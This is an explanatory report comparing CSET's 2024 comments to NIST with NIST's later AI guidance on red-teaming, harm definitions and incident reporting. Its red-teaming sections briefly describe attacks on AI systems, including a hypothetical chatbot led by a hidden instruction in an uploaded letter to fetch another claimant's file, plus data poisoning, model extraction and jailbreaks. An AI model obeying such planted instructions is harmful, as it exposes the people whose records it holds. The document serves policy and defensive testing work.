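# CSET's February 2024 comments to NIST on its duties under the AI executive order

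## What did NIST ask, and which parts did CSET answer?

On 2 February 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sent eleven pages of advice on artificial intelligence to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CSET is a policy research organisation within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurements, standards and technical guidance. Its guidance on AI is voluntary.

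Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI of 30 October 2023, gave NIST several tasks. NIST had to write guidelines for developing AI safely, including guidelines for red-teaming, which is structured testing in which people try to make a system fail or misbehave to find its flaws. It also had to help the Commerce Department report on synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, audio and video) and plan American work on international AI standards. To get advice before drafting, NIST issued a request for information (RFI), a federal notice used to ask the public for facts and advice.

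### The notice of 21 December 2023

NIST (2023) gave respondents six weeks, and CSET filed on the last day. NIST capped each response at 25 pages, let respondents choose their topics, and said it was especially interested in "specific and actionable" information. The notice listed the docket number for responses as NIST-2023-0309, but NIST's *Reminder to Submit Comments by 2/2/2024* gave NIST-2023-0009, which NIST used again in May 2024.

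The notice had three parts, with 54 suggested topics between them. More than half of the topics fell in Part 1, on safety and security guidelines, where NIST described three pieces of work:

- A companion for generative AI to the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), NIST's voluntary framework of 2023, which sorts the management of AI risks into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The thirteen topics here ranged from watermarking to the criteria for calling something an error, incident or negative impact.
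- Guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, above all where a capability could cause harm. NIST asked about test environments and metrics, about measuring whether a model helps people build weapons or break into computers, and about whether evaluation methods hold up over time and across sectors.
- Guidelines for red-teaming, chiefly for developers of "dual-use" foundation models. A foundation model is one trained on broad data that people can adapt to many uses; the order called it dual-use if it could also pose a serious risk to security or public safety. NIST listed twelve topics, among them who should sit on a red team, what exercises cost small organisations, and whether to test models, whole systems or deployments.

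Part 2 dealt with synthetic content. The order required the Commerce Secretary to report to the White House on existing standards and tools for reducing the risks of such content, and NIST wanted material for that report. NIST asked about tracing where content comes from, labelling it, detecting synthetic content, and how easily a hostile user can defeat each method. It also asked how to stop generative models from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

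Part 3 concerned global technical standards. The order gave Commerce 270 days to produce a plan for promoting AI standards abroad. NIST listed fourteen topics for comment, including terminology, data practices, risk management, ways to get organisations to adopt standards, and effects on trade.

### What CSET took up

CSET (2024) announced six topics at the head of its response, in wording that follows NIST's closely.

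| CSET's topic | Where NIST raised it | Section of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Part 1, red-teaming guidelines | 4.1(a)(ii) |
| Criteria for defining an error, incident or negative impact | Part 1, companion to the AI RMF | 4.1(a)(i)(A) and (C) |
| Governance policies and technical requirements for handling them | Part 1, companion to the AI RMF | 4.1(a)(i)(A) and (C) |
| AI risk management and governance | Part 3 | 11(b) |
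| Strategies for driving adoption of standards | Part 3 | 11(b) |
| Mechanisms, venues and partners for standards development | Part 3 | 11(b) |

Leaving red-teaming aside, these headings correspond to only five of NIST's 54 topics. On red-teaming, CSET wrote mainly about what to test, who should test it, and how to fit an exercise to a particular risk. It did not discuss what red-teaming costs small organisations.

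CSET's risk management advice is in a slightly odd place in the table. The advice is about documenting who decides what, and when, at each stage of an AI system's life. NIST asked about documentation directly in Part 1, but CSET filed its answer under the standards questions in Part 3. A reader who follows only CSET's cross-references would therefore compare the advice with the wrong NIST document.

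Most of the content came from work CSET had already published, and its page for the response lists six items. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* supplied the red-teaming section. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* and *Understanding AI Harms* informed the definitions, and *AI Incident Collection* informed the advice on reporting. *Translating AI Risk Management Into Practice* was the basis for the documentation advice, and *Repurposing the Wheel* was the basis for both sections on standards. For incident severity, CSET used an outside framework by the Special Competitive Studies Project (a think tank) and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory.

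### What CSET left out

CSET did not answer Part 2, which covered synthetic content. The closest its response comes is the phrase "detrimental content" in a list of types of harm.

CSET discussed evaluation under its other topics and gave the science of evaluation no section of its own, although descriptions of the response sometimes list it as a separate subject. Evaluation comes up in red-teaming, in two proposals for testbeds (controlled facilities for trying out systems, tests or standards), and in a proposal to study how accreditation bodies could check that organisations apply standards properly. CSET also briefly expressed hope that regular summits would sustain progress on evaluation metrics. It took no position on which benchmarks are sound, how far a result in one sector carries over to another, or when to run randomised trials with human subjects, although NIST had raised all of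 these.

A second Georgetown response may explain some of the confusion. Redmiles, Bargal and colleagues (2024) filed separately from CSET on the same day, for the university's Massive Data Institute, part of its school of public policy, and they did address synthetic content. Six of their eleven comments concern AI-generated intimate imagery: what to call it, how to deter people from making and viewing it, how to prevent models from generating it, how to test those safeguards, how to get images taken down, and how to evaluate systems for sexual expression. They also reported that people who see warnings about deepfakes behave slightly more cautiously but start to mistake real profiles for fake ones. In answer to some of NIST's evaluation questions, they recommended structured surveys to measure what the public considers fair or risky.

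### What NIST published afterwards

NIST had drafts ready by spring. In a notice of 7 May 2024, NIST (2024) asked for comments on four of them:

- NIST AI 600-1, the Generative AI Profile, which is the companion to the AI RMF that Part 1 had promised;
- NIST AI 100-5, the plan for global engagement on AI standards;
- NIST AI 100-4, on synthetic content;
- NIST SP 800-218A, on secure software development for generative AI.

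According to the notice, responses to the RFI informed the first three drafts, and a workshop in January 2024 informed the software draft. This is the most direct official statement linking the consultation to later guidance, but it refers to the responses collectively, and NIST did not say which ones influenced the drafts.

*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4) is an overview of technical methods for "digital content transparency", which means letting people find out where content came from and whether AI made it. NIST also covered some of this material in an appendix to the Generative AI Profile, where it described watermarks, recorded metadata, digital fingerprints and human authentication, and warned that choosing a watermark for its durability can affect how much computing it takes. By January 2025, other NIST guidance cited AI 100-4 to support the point that a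 visible watermark on an AI-generated video of a person could make the video less useful for deceiving people. CSET's response could have shaped this work only through its general remarks on harm.

NIST published the final version of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) on 26 July 2024. The profile defines twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, from false statements delivered with confidence to easier access to weapons information. It suggests actions against these risks under the four functions of the AI RMF, mostly concerning governance, content provenance, testing before deployment, and incident disclosure.

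The same month, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI), which NIST had set up to test advanced models and write guidance, published *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), or NIST AI 800-1. It is draft guidance for developers on preventing deliberate misuse of their models, for example to build weapons, attack computers or generate abusive images. Its seven objectives run from anticipating misuse before a model exists to being open about the risks afterwards. AISI excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination from the draft's scope, so it could not have used much of what CSET wrote about harm.

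AISI released a second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, on 15 January 2025. NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, credited feedback from more than 70 experts on the first draft. The second draft added appendices on measurement, on chemical and biological misuse, and on cyber misuse. It also added roles for cloud providers, app stores, outside auditors and others beyond the original developer.

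Five days later President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The revocation ended the tasks but did not withdraw what NIST had already published. The AI RMF was older than the order, and AISI had also tied its second draft to the National AI Initiative Act and a presidential memorandum of October 2024. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established AISI as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By late 2026 NIST was using the abbreviation CAISSI, in which the SI apparently stands for "super intelligence". NIST's main AI page, which dates from 2017 and was last modified in September 2026, is now also titled *Super intelligence*.

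NIST seems never to have finalised AI 800-1, its guidelines on misuse risk. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page that the institute last updated on 17 January 2025, lists only the second public draft and invites comments until 15 March 2025. A later NIST news list, running to the end of November 2026, includes newer documents in the same series but no final AI 800-1.

Meanwhile the centre turned to evaluation, and in January 2026 it opened a draft of NIST AI 800-2 for comment. As NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains, the draft covers only tests that run automatically against a fixed benchmark, and it takes technical staff through choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. According to NIST AI 800-3, which the agency announced in NIST's *New Report*, evaluators get more valid results if they state explicitly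 which statistical model they use to analyse them. NIST AI 800-4 collects current practices and problems after deployment. The latest draft, dated 24 November 2026, is about how to evaluate uplift, meaning how much a system adds to what people could do without it. The agency asked for comments in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and will accept them until 22 February 2027.

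Besides issuing guidance, the centre has evaluated Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks that the centre worked on with the company Scale AI. In July 2026, NIST also began a programme called AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that it will grade models on exclusive data, and Bennet (2026), in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, reported that it starts with quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme is worth comparing with CSET's advice because CSET had asked for testbeds. CSET offered no advice on benchmarks or statistics, so there is nothing to compare with the guidance on those subjects.

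### How to judge a parallel

Several passages in these documents give the same advice as CSET. This report calls them parallels. A parallel may exist because someone at NIST read CSET's response, because many people were saying the same thing in 2024, or because NIST already held the view when it wrote its questions.

A match between a commenter's advice and NIST's later changes is weak evidence that the comment caused them. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research institutions, commented on the first misuse-risk draft and afterwards wrote that "NIST adopted many of our recommendations". The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, was likewise pleased in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) to find changes in line with its earlier feedback. Both may be right, but more than 70 experts commented on the first draft, so most changes would have pleased several of them, and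 each could sincerely believe that their own comment was responsible.

Three tests help to narrow things down.

A NIST citation to one of the six CSET publications would show that the drafters knew the work, though they might have found it without CSET's response. A missing citation shows less, because NIST's reference lists contain papers, reports and standards, not individual replies to the RFI. A response could therefore have changed a draft without being cited.

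Many people in 2024 wanted outside experts to take part in red-teaming, but probably very few besides CSET proposed an AI counterpart to the international body that blacklists countries over money laundering. If that proposal had appeared in a NIST plan, CSET would be the obvious candidate for its source.

Before CSET commented, NIST's question had already named models, systems and deployments as possible units for red-teaming. A later recommendation to test at all of those levels therefore agrees with both CSET's comments and NIST's earlier list.

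NIST cited none of the six CSET publications in the Generative AI Profile or in either misuse-risk draft. The Profile's only CSET reference is an explainer by Burtell and colleagues on how language models predict the next word. The first misuse-risk draft has 50 endnotes, none of which cites CSET. The second has 111, one of which cites *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, a 2022 paper by Lohn and Jackson, in a passage on whether AI favours attackers or defenders in cyberspace. So NIST's staff did read CSET's work, but the works they cited were on other subjects.

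NIST's acknowledgements also point to sources other than CSET. NIST credited the profile to its Generative AI Public Working Group, an open online forum, and said the profile focuses on governance, provenance, testing and incident disclosure because the group did. The group was already active in December 2023, when NIST told respondents to the RFI to take its work into account. NIST said public comments from "several Requests for Information" also informed the profile. These could include CSET's, but NIST did not name CSET. When NIST announced the second draft of AI 800-1, the only comments it credited were those on the first draft.

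## What did CSET want red-teaming to include, and does NIST's guidance match?

Executive Order 14110 defined AI red-teaming broadly, as any "structured testing effort" to find flaws in an AI system (quoted in full in Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). These flaws might be harmful or discriminatory outputs, unexpected behaviour, limitations, or openings for misuse. The order described testing as often done with the developers in a controlled setting, and usually by dedicated teams using adversarial methods, which means acting as an attacker would.

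The term is narrower in computer security, where a red team imitates an attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* points out that the order's definition is not limited to security and does not require an attack. A company could run a structured check for biased answers, with no attacker in mind, and call it red-teaming. Feffer and colleagues found the definition "strikingly vague". It leaves open which risks red-teaming can catch, who besides the developers should take part, and what should happen to the findings. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) reports that the term had "taken on a life of its own" among companies, regulators and the public.

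CSET had already complained about how people were using the term "red-teaming". Its article *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* starts with the DEF CON hacker conference of August 2023, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models in a competition that the White House co-hosted. Participants tried to prompt the models into misbehaving, for example by confidently giving a wrong answer to a maths problem or revealing a fake credit card number.

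CSET thought testing a model only with prompts was closer to stress testing, in which engineers push software to its limits, than to a security exercise. Prompts alone may not reveal whether a thief can copy the model, whether an attacker can corrupt its training data, or whether a plug-in lets outsiders extract private files. Many AI systems take no natural-language input, so testers can't use prompts on them. CSET wanted a shared definition that covered both safety (harm from misuse or malfunction) and security (defence against attackers). It noted that some companies already tested more widely. Google, for example, tried planting backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger word.

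### Four levels of testing

In its response to NIST, CSET addressed this complaint by recommending security-focused red-teaming at four levels: the model, the system, the interaction between user and machine, and the operational deployment. CSET did not define the levels, but an example shows why someone might want all four. Suppose a benefits agency puts a chatbot on its website and gives it access to claimants' records.

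At the model level, testers have only the language model. They can check whether it invents eligibility rules or gives worse advice to people with foreign names, but not whether it leaks the agency's records, because it isn't connected to those records yet.

At the system level, the testers add the records database, the content filter and the rest of the software to the test. One of them uploads a letter containing a hidden instruction to fetch another claimant's file. The chatbot retrieves the file because the agency's programmers gave it access to every record when it needed only the current user's.

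A test of user-machine interaction includes the people who will use the chatbot. For example, a caseworker might ask for a summary of a long file, trust the summary even though the chatbot left out a disability, and refuse the claim. This harm requires no attacker. Testers who only read the chatbot's output might notice the omission, but they would not learn whether caseworkers check summaries against the file.

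At the deployment level, testers examine the chatbot along with everything around it in actual use. For example, they might find that an impostor who knows a claimant's date of birth can get through the agency's login and see the claimant's record through the chatbot. The chatbot works as designed in this case, but the login, which the earlier tests left out, is weak.

Testing the finished service could in principle reveal all of these faults, but testers would find them late and have more trouble working out which part to repair. CSET gave priority to the system and deployment levels, especially for possible government uses, because people understood vulnerabilities at those levels less well.

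### Who should test, and where

CSET also sorted red-teaming by who controls it:

- The developer's employees design, direct and carry out the test.
- The developer's employees design and direct the test, perhaps with outside advice, and outside experts carry it out.
- An independent organisation designs, directs, carries out and oversees the test, and the developer only provides access.

CSET recommended all three arrangements for foundation models, frontier models (the most capable of their time) and safety-critical systems. It did not explain why, but the reasons are fairly easy to guess. A developer's staff know the system and can start early. Outside experts working with the company may know more about a particular danger, but they mostly test what the company asks them to. An independent organisation can look for faults that the company would prefer not to find.

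CSET thought the choice of testers should depend on the risk. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it suggested subject experts, who can help determine whether a model is dangerous in anyone's hands or only in an expert's. Some testers for nuclear security might have to come from the federal government, since the relevant knowledge may be classified. For discriminatory output, CSET wanted members of the affected communities to take part. It admitted that this takes a lot of work, because participants may first need training in what the models can and cannot do.

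CSET also suggested building cyber ranges (isolated environments for practising attacks) or similar testbeds specifically for foundation models, so that research could continue as the models improved. It wanted the logs of red-teaming exercises secured too, since a record of successful attacks would help future attackers.

### What the Generative AI Profile adopted

The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 covers much of the same ground, but it groups red teams by who takes part, whereas CSET's arrangements describe who is in charge. The Profile's appendix lists four types: the general public, experts, a combination of the two, and people working with generative AI. A team of biologists would count as experts whether the developer employs them or a university sends them. A developer could therefore use all four types without giving up control of a test.

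NIST's list is closer to one by Feffer and colleagues, whose paper NIST included in the profile's references. They found that red teams generally consisted of chosen experts, crowds of volunteers or paid workers, or language models. CSET did not mention using AI to test AI, which NIST said can cost less than human testing alone.

Elsewhere in the profile, NIST does suggest policies for independent evaluations whose type and robustness are "proportional to the identified risks" (GV-3.2-001). It also calls for internal and external evaluations both before and after deployment (GV-1.2-002). These evaluations don't have to be red-teaming, and the evaluator doesn't have to design the test, so the two actions only partly match CSET's third arrangement.

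On security the match is closer. Action MS-2.7-007 recommends red-teaming against several attacks that go beyond asking a chatbot rude questions:

- prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads;
- data poisoning, which corrupts what the model learns from;
- model extraction, which copies a model by querying it;
- membership inference, which reveals whether the training data included a particular record.

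A further action, MS-2.10-001, applies red-teaming to privacy, including leaks of personal information and of users' locations. Both are in line with CSET's article. NIST also warned that jailbreaking tests, which try to talk a model out of its restrictions, may not systematically assess validity or reliability, meaning how well a system works. CSET had a different concern about these tests, which was that they overlook attackers.

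NIST kept the order's broad definition of red-teaming, which doesn't mention an adversary, and classed red-teaming as a form of "structured public feedback", alongside focus groups and field tests. Like CSET, it wanted teams with domain expertise and varied backgrounds. NIST's profile also explains that risks can arise at the level of a model or system, a particular application, or a whole ecosystem, but it describes risk in general and does not include a plan for red-teaming at those levels.

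### What changed between the two misuse-risk drafts

Practice 4.2 of the misuse-risk guidelines, NIST AI 800-1, gives red-teaming the narrower purpose of finding out whether a hostile user could get past a model's safeguards. In both drafts, the red team has a definite goal and at least as much information as an attacker would have, and the developer compares the team's skill, time and resources with the attacker's. This is close to the cybersecurity meaning that CSET wanted to restore. Both drafts separately suggest using cybersecurity red teams to test whether intruders could steal the model.

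The guidance on independence began near CSET's position and moved away from it in the second draft. In July 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute told developers to "rely on" teams of external experts who were "meaningfully independent from the model developer". In January 2025, it listed independence as one factor to consider when choosing a team, along with expertise, diversity of perspectives and freedom from conflicting incentives. A developer could satisfy the second draft with its own staff.

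The guidance did move closer to CSET's recommendation on testing at different levels. Practice 4.2 in the first draft mentions different levels of access, from a public interface to the model's own code and parameters, but does not recommend testing at different levels. In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside a downstream system. It also advised developers, in Practice 4.1, to evaluate capabilities during training, after training, and once the model is part of a larger system. The list in Practice 4.2 only partly matches CSET's four levels. It splits the model level in two and includes the system level, but has no separate test of how people use the system or of the service around it.

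The timing also makes CSET a less likely source of the addition. AISI had CSET's advice on levels five months before the first draft but left it out of Practice 4.2. The comments on that draft seem a more likely cause.

### What NIST had already asked about

Most of CSET's red-teaming advice answers a topic that NIST had listed in its request for information, often in similar words.

| CSET's advice | Topic in NIST's notice |
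|---|---|
| Test the model, system, user interaction and deployment | The right unit of analysis: "models, systems, deployments, etc." |
| Use in-house, mixed and independent testing | Internal and external review across the AI life cycle |
| Match the testers to the risk | Exercises for weapons risks, discriminatory output and hallucinations; the best mix of people on a team |
| Build cyber ranges or testbeds | Test environments for evaluating AI |
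| Secure the logs | Protecting privacy, security and intellectual property when sharing information |

The order had also told NIST to work with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to ensure that testing environments were available, as NIST explained on its website. That leaves few matches for which CSET would be the obvious source. CSET's own additions were the user-machine level, a way of sorting tests by who controls them, and the recommendation to use all three arrangements together. None of these appears in NIST's four team types or in Practice 4.2. The matches are therefore weak evidence that CSET influenced the guidance.

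NIST had other advice to draw on besides CSET's. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the university brought together experts from government, companies and academia in February 2024 to advise NIST on red-teaming.

### Objections to relying on red-teaming

Critics doubt that red-teaming can do as much as policymakers expect of it. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, covering Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude, and the models at DEF CON. They found no standard for what to disclose. The public could see specific examples of harmful behaviour from only three of the six, and a full set of attacks, 38,961 in total, from only one of those. Testers with little time tended to stick to harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. Feffer and colleagues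 conclude that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them.

CSET would agree with much of this. In an earlier article, it called red-teaming one phase in a broader process and warned that a red-teamed model is not necessarily safe or secure. It left that warning out of its response to NIST, although NIST had asked about the limitations of red-teaming and what could fill the gaps. The finding about hurried testers also applies to CSET's advice to involve affected communities. Untrained volunteers in a short session would probably find the easy harms again, so the training CSET mentioned matters a great deal.

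Cost is a bigger gap. NIST asked whether small organisations could afford red-teaming, but CSET gave no figures and suggested no cheaper option. CSET did not insist on all twelve combinations of the four levels and three arrangements, but it did not say which ones a small company could skip. Its advice applied to any safety-critical system, including one from a small medical start-up. NIST's guidance is more flexible. The profile ties independent evaluation to the size of the risk, and the second misuse-risk draft allows practice to vary with the developer's "size and resources".

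There was also no agreement on how to do the testing. At a workshop CSET held in December 2024, people from academia, government and the private sector generally agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods, but acknowledged that no best practices existed (CSET, 2025). In its article on the workshop, CSET said more bluntly than it had to NIST that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can never prove that there are none, so people should treat the result as a snapshot under particular conditions.

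To improve red-teaming, CSET suggested that testers attack a model with and without its safeguards and compare the results, which AISI also recommended in January 2025. Testers could measure the difference by counting how many characters or words they have to change in a prompt to defeat each version. CSET again recommended testing whole systems, since a test of a language model alone cannot show what happens when it exchanges data with a search engine or another service. It also wanted NIST to collect and publish best practices, or at least to remain a place where people could work them out.

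In a later pilot evaluation called ARIA, NIST (2025) combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing, and drew on both expert judgements and the human testers' perceptions. This fits CSET's view that red-teaming is one phase among several.

### Who gets to test independently?

CSET said only that the developer should give independent testers whatever access they need. Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) were more specific in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a non-profit. They argued that outside testers need access, independence, expertise and resources, and that the ordinary commercial interface to a model may not be enough. They recommended that developers or public bodies build "research APIs", interfaces through which outsiders could, for example, fine-tune a model (train it further)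 or compare related models, with security measures to stop the model itself from leaking.

Ee and colleagues also wanted outside testers to choose their own methods and scope, and wanted NIST to set minimum resources for them. They cited the six months OpenAI spent evaluating GPT-4 before release as a rough guide to the time involved. They also noted that testers who depend on the developer for money and computing power are less independent, a problem CSET did not mention. Public funding was one of the solutions they proposed.

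Practice 4.2 deals with all four of their conditions, and in that respect it is closer to their response than to CSET's. But others asked for the same things, so this parallel is not strong evidence of influence either.

By 2026 the US government was seeking early access for itself. In April Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that this alarmed officials and helped bring about a new executive order, which set up a voluntary testing framework and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Senator Mark Warner welcomed testing before deployment but, The Record reported, criticised the administration for scrapping Biden's order, which did some of the same things.

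The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that the framework could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria cover too few models, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Companies that take part may face more detailed questions about their training data and their own red-teaming results.

Government review would count as CSET's third arrangement only if officials, not developers, design and run the tests. Even then, developers could refuse to be tested, because the order relies on voluntary cooperation.

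## How did CSET propose to define harm and report incidents, and what did NIST choose?

NIST had asked what should count as an error, an incident or a negative impact, and what rules organisations need for handling one. The definition matters because people who define harm differently count different things. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, pointed to two public collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Both show incidents rising steeply, but their totals differ widely.

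### CSET's four-part definition

CSET told NIST that AI harm has four components:

- an affected entity, such as a person, a company, a place or the natural environment;
- harm to that entity, or the potential for harm;
- a direct link between the harm and an AI system;
- the behaviour of that system, which is what the harm must be linked to.

The AI need not be the only cause of a "direct" harm, but the harm must be one that would not have happened if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. In Hoffmann and Frase's first example, a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall in 2017 because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but the AI played no part in the crash, so this was not AI harm. In their second example, a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its model had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians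 and recognised the victim too late, so this was AI harm.

CSET also described three routes to harm. An AI system can cause harm unintentionally, as in Arizona. It can cause harm intentionally, as when someone uses it to make deepfake pornography of a real person, though the intention is presumably that of whoever built or used the system. People and other AI systems can also harm an AI system. This last route doesn't fit the definition very well, because if a hacker corrupts a model's training data, the model's behaviour may not have harmed anyone yet.

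The definition includes potential harm, but CSET wanted records to keep it apart from harm that had actually occurred. Hoffmann and Frase explained the difference with a self-driving car that fails to see a red light when the sun is at a certain angle:

- If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event.
- If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near-miss.
- If the junction is empty, it is still a harm issue, because the same fault could plausibly hurt someone later.

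Developers can use records of potential harm to fix a fault before it injures anyone. Records of actual harm show whether existing precautions work and sometimes reveal harms that nobody expected.

In practice, the distinction between actual and potential harm works best for tangible harms, such as injury, financial loss and damage to property. CSET's annotators often disagreed about whether an intangible harm had occurred. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that a disappointment for the fans, and others would say that the referee suffered emotional distress. When Hoffmann and Frase adapted their framework for the AI Incident Database, they dropped the distinction for intangible harms, which include discrimination and violations of rights. CSET didn't mention this difficulty to NIST.

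### Who should report what

CSET recommended three kinds of incident reporting because it thought each would make up for the limits of the others. The table combines CSET's response with the fuller list in Frase and Dixon's *AI Incident Collection*.

| Type | How it works | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | The law requires certain organisations to report certain incidents | Consistent reports, fewer gaps, more detail about causes | Paperwork, especially for small firms; slow to set up and change; needs enforcement |
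| Voluntary | Organisations may report, usually with guidance on how | Flexible, with less work for those reporting | Firms may leave out whatever embarrasses them; patchy data |
| Citizen | Journalists, academics, non-profits and members of the public report | Quick to start; likely to catch new kinds of harm | The least consistent; rarely explains the cause; interest fades |

Frase and Dixon used banking to show why rigid rules aren't enough. American banks must file a standard form for any transaction above $10,000, so criminals found ways to move money without triggering it. A later rule also required banks to report suspicious activity, including transactions that just looked wrong, and gave them room for free text. These reports are messier to analyse but much better at catching new schemes. For AI, Frase and Dixon wanted several triggers for a report, based on factors such as severity,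 the number of people affected and the sector. A death might call for a short report quickly and an analysis of the cause later, while a robot vacuum cleaner stuck on the stairs would need no report.

CSET proposed that developers and deployers trace all errors internally, ideally with guidance from NIST, but be required to report only serious or novel ones. Regulators and the federal government would define what was serious. The requirement to report novel errors could be hard to meet, because a company must first recognise that an error is new, and CSET itself says citizen reporting is the type most likely to catch novel harms.

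CSET made a fuller case for mandatory reporting a month later. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) compared two systems for recording medical errors in New York. The state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. A national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, collected 176 from the state over a similar period. The two counts may not be fully comparable, because the Joint Commission's system was for events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm.

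The evidence from road safety has a similar weakness. The federal highway safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. After ordering manufacturers to report crashes, it recorded 522 in under two years. Some of the increase must come from comparing investigations with reports, and some may come from having more such cars on the road. But these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap in either case.

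### How serious is an incident?

Where companies must report only serious errors, CSET wanted seriousness to depend on how many people were exposed to the error as well as how badly each victim was hurt. Otherwise, a long-running fault that does a little harm to many people would rarely count as serious.

To see why this is difficult, suppose an AI system that ranks emergency calls puts three callers too low in the queue, and all three suffer permanent brain damage before an ambulance arrives. Also suppose a phone company's AI billing system overcharges two million customers by $12 each, or $24 million in total.

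The emergency calls are serious and the overcharges trivial if judged by intensity alone, but the overcharges are far worse if judged by the number of people harmed. To combine the two measures, a regulator has to decide how many $12 losses are as bad as one brain injury. The emergency calls are the worse incident if that number is above about 667,000, which means valuing the injury at more than $8 million, and the billing error is worse if the number is lower.

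Exposure complicates this further, because if the emergency system ranked 40,000 calls before anyone noticed the fault, 40,000 people were exposed to it, although only three were hurt.

CSET was testing whether four factors could be used to grade incidents after the fact: scale, scope, disproportionality and duration. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2023) had proposed them with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, in a framework designed to pick out uses of AI that deserve regulation. CSET's response didn't define the factors or offer a formula. In human-rights work, scale usually means how grave a harm is and scope means how many people it reaches. Disproportionality would matter if, say, all three callers had foreign accents, and duration would matter if the overcharging went on for a year.

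Preliminary results from the AI Incident Database suggested that they could, but the range of values for each factor depended on the type of harm. CSET therefore concluded that severity levels for different types "are not easily comparable". A "high" rating for financial loss would not mean the same as a "high" rating for injury. Separate reporting thresholds for injuries and financial losses would avoid the comparison and fit Frase and Dixon's idea of several triggers.

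CSET stopped annotating incidents in June 2024, after nearly 300. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses language models to rate incidents in the same database on thirteen types of harm, ten of them based on CSET's taxonomy. Each type has its own five-level scale, from negligible to catastrophic. The tracker rates each incident separately, so it misses harm that builds up over many events, such as job losses.

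### What the Generative AI Profile chose

In the Generative AI Profile, NIST used a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, instead of CSET's. Under the OECD definition, an AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of AI "directly or indirectly contributes" to harm. The harm can be to people's physical or mental health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment.

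The OECD's wording is broader than CSET's definition on causation. Suppose a bank clerk is already going to refuse a loan, and a faulty AI credit score makes the clerk more confident. Under CSET's definition there is no direct link, because the applicant would have lost the loan anyway. Under the OECD's, the score might count as having contributed. CSET's test excludes incidents in which AI was present but made no difference to the outcome, but it requires investigators to work out what would have happened otherwise, and early reports may not contain enough information for that. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) cites Hoffmann and Frase on how hard it is to tell direct from indirect effects.

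The OECD's definition is narrower because it covers only events that contribute to actual harm. NIST covered potential harm in a separate action, MG-4.3-002, which suggests that organisations record and track errors, near-misses and negative impacts. This is close to CSET's advice to collect reports of both actual and potential harm but keep the two separate.

For the reports themselves, action GV-4.3-002 suggests that organisations settle on a minimum set of criteria, and gives nine examples:

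- system ID
- title
- reporter
- system or source
- "data reported" (possibly a misprint for the date)
- date of incident
- description
- impacts
- stakeholders affected

None of these fields records severity, the number of people exposed, or whether harm occurred or was narrowly avoided. A reporter could include all of that in the description, but anyone comparing many reports would then have to read each one. Elsewhere, the Profile addresses causes by recommending post-mortem analyses.

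NIST said that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents, only public databases whose maintainers decided case by case what to include. It suggested that organisations share incidents through these databases and follow the reporting laws that already applied to them, such as those on autonomous vehicle crashes. In CSET's terms, this covers internal tracking and voluntary reporting. NIST could not have added a mandatory tier because its guidance is voluntary.

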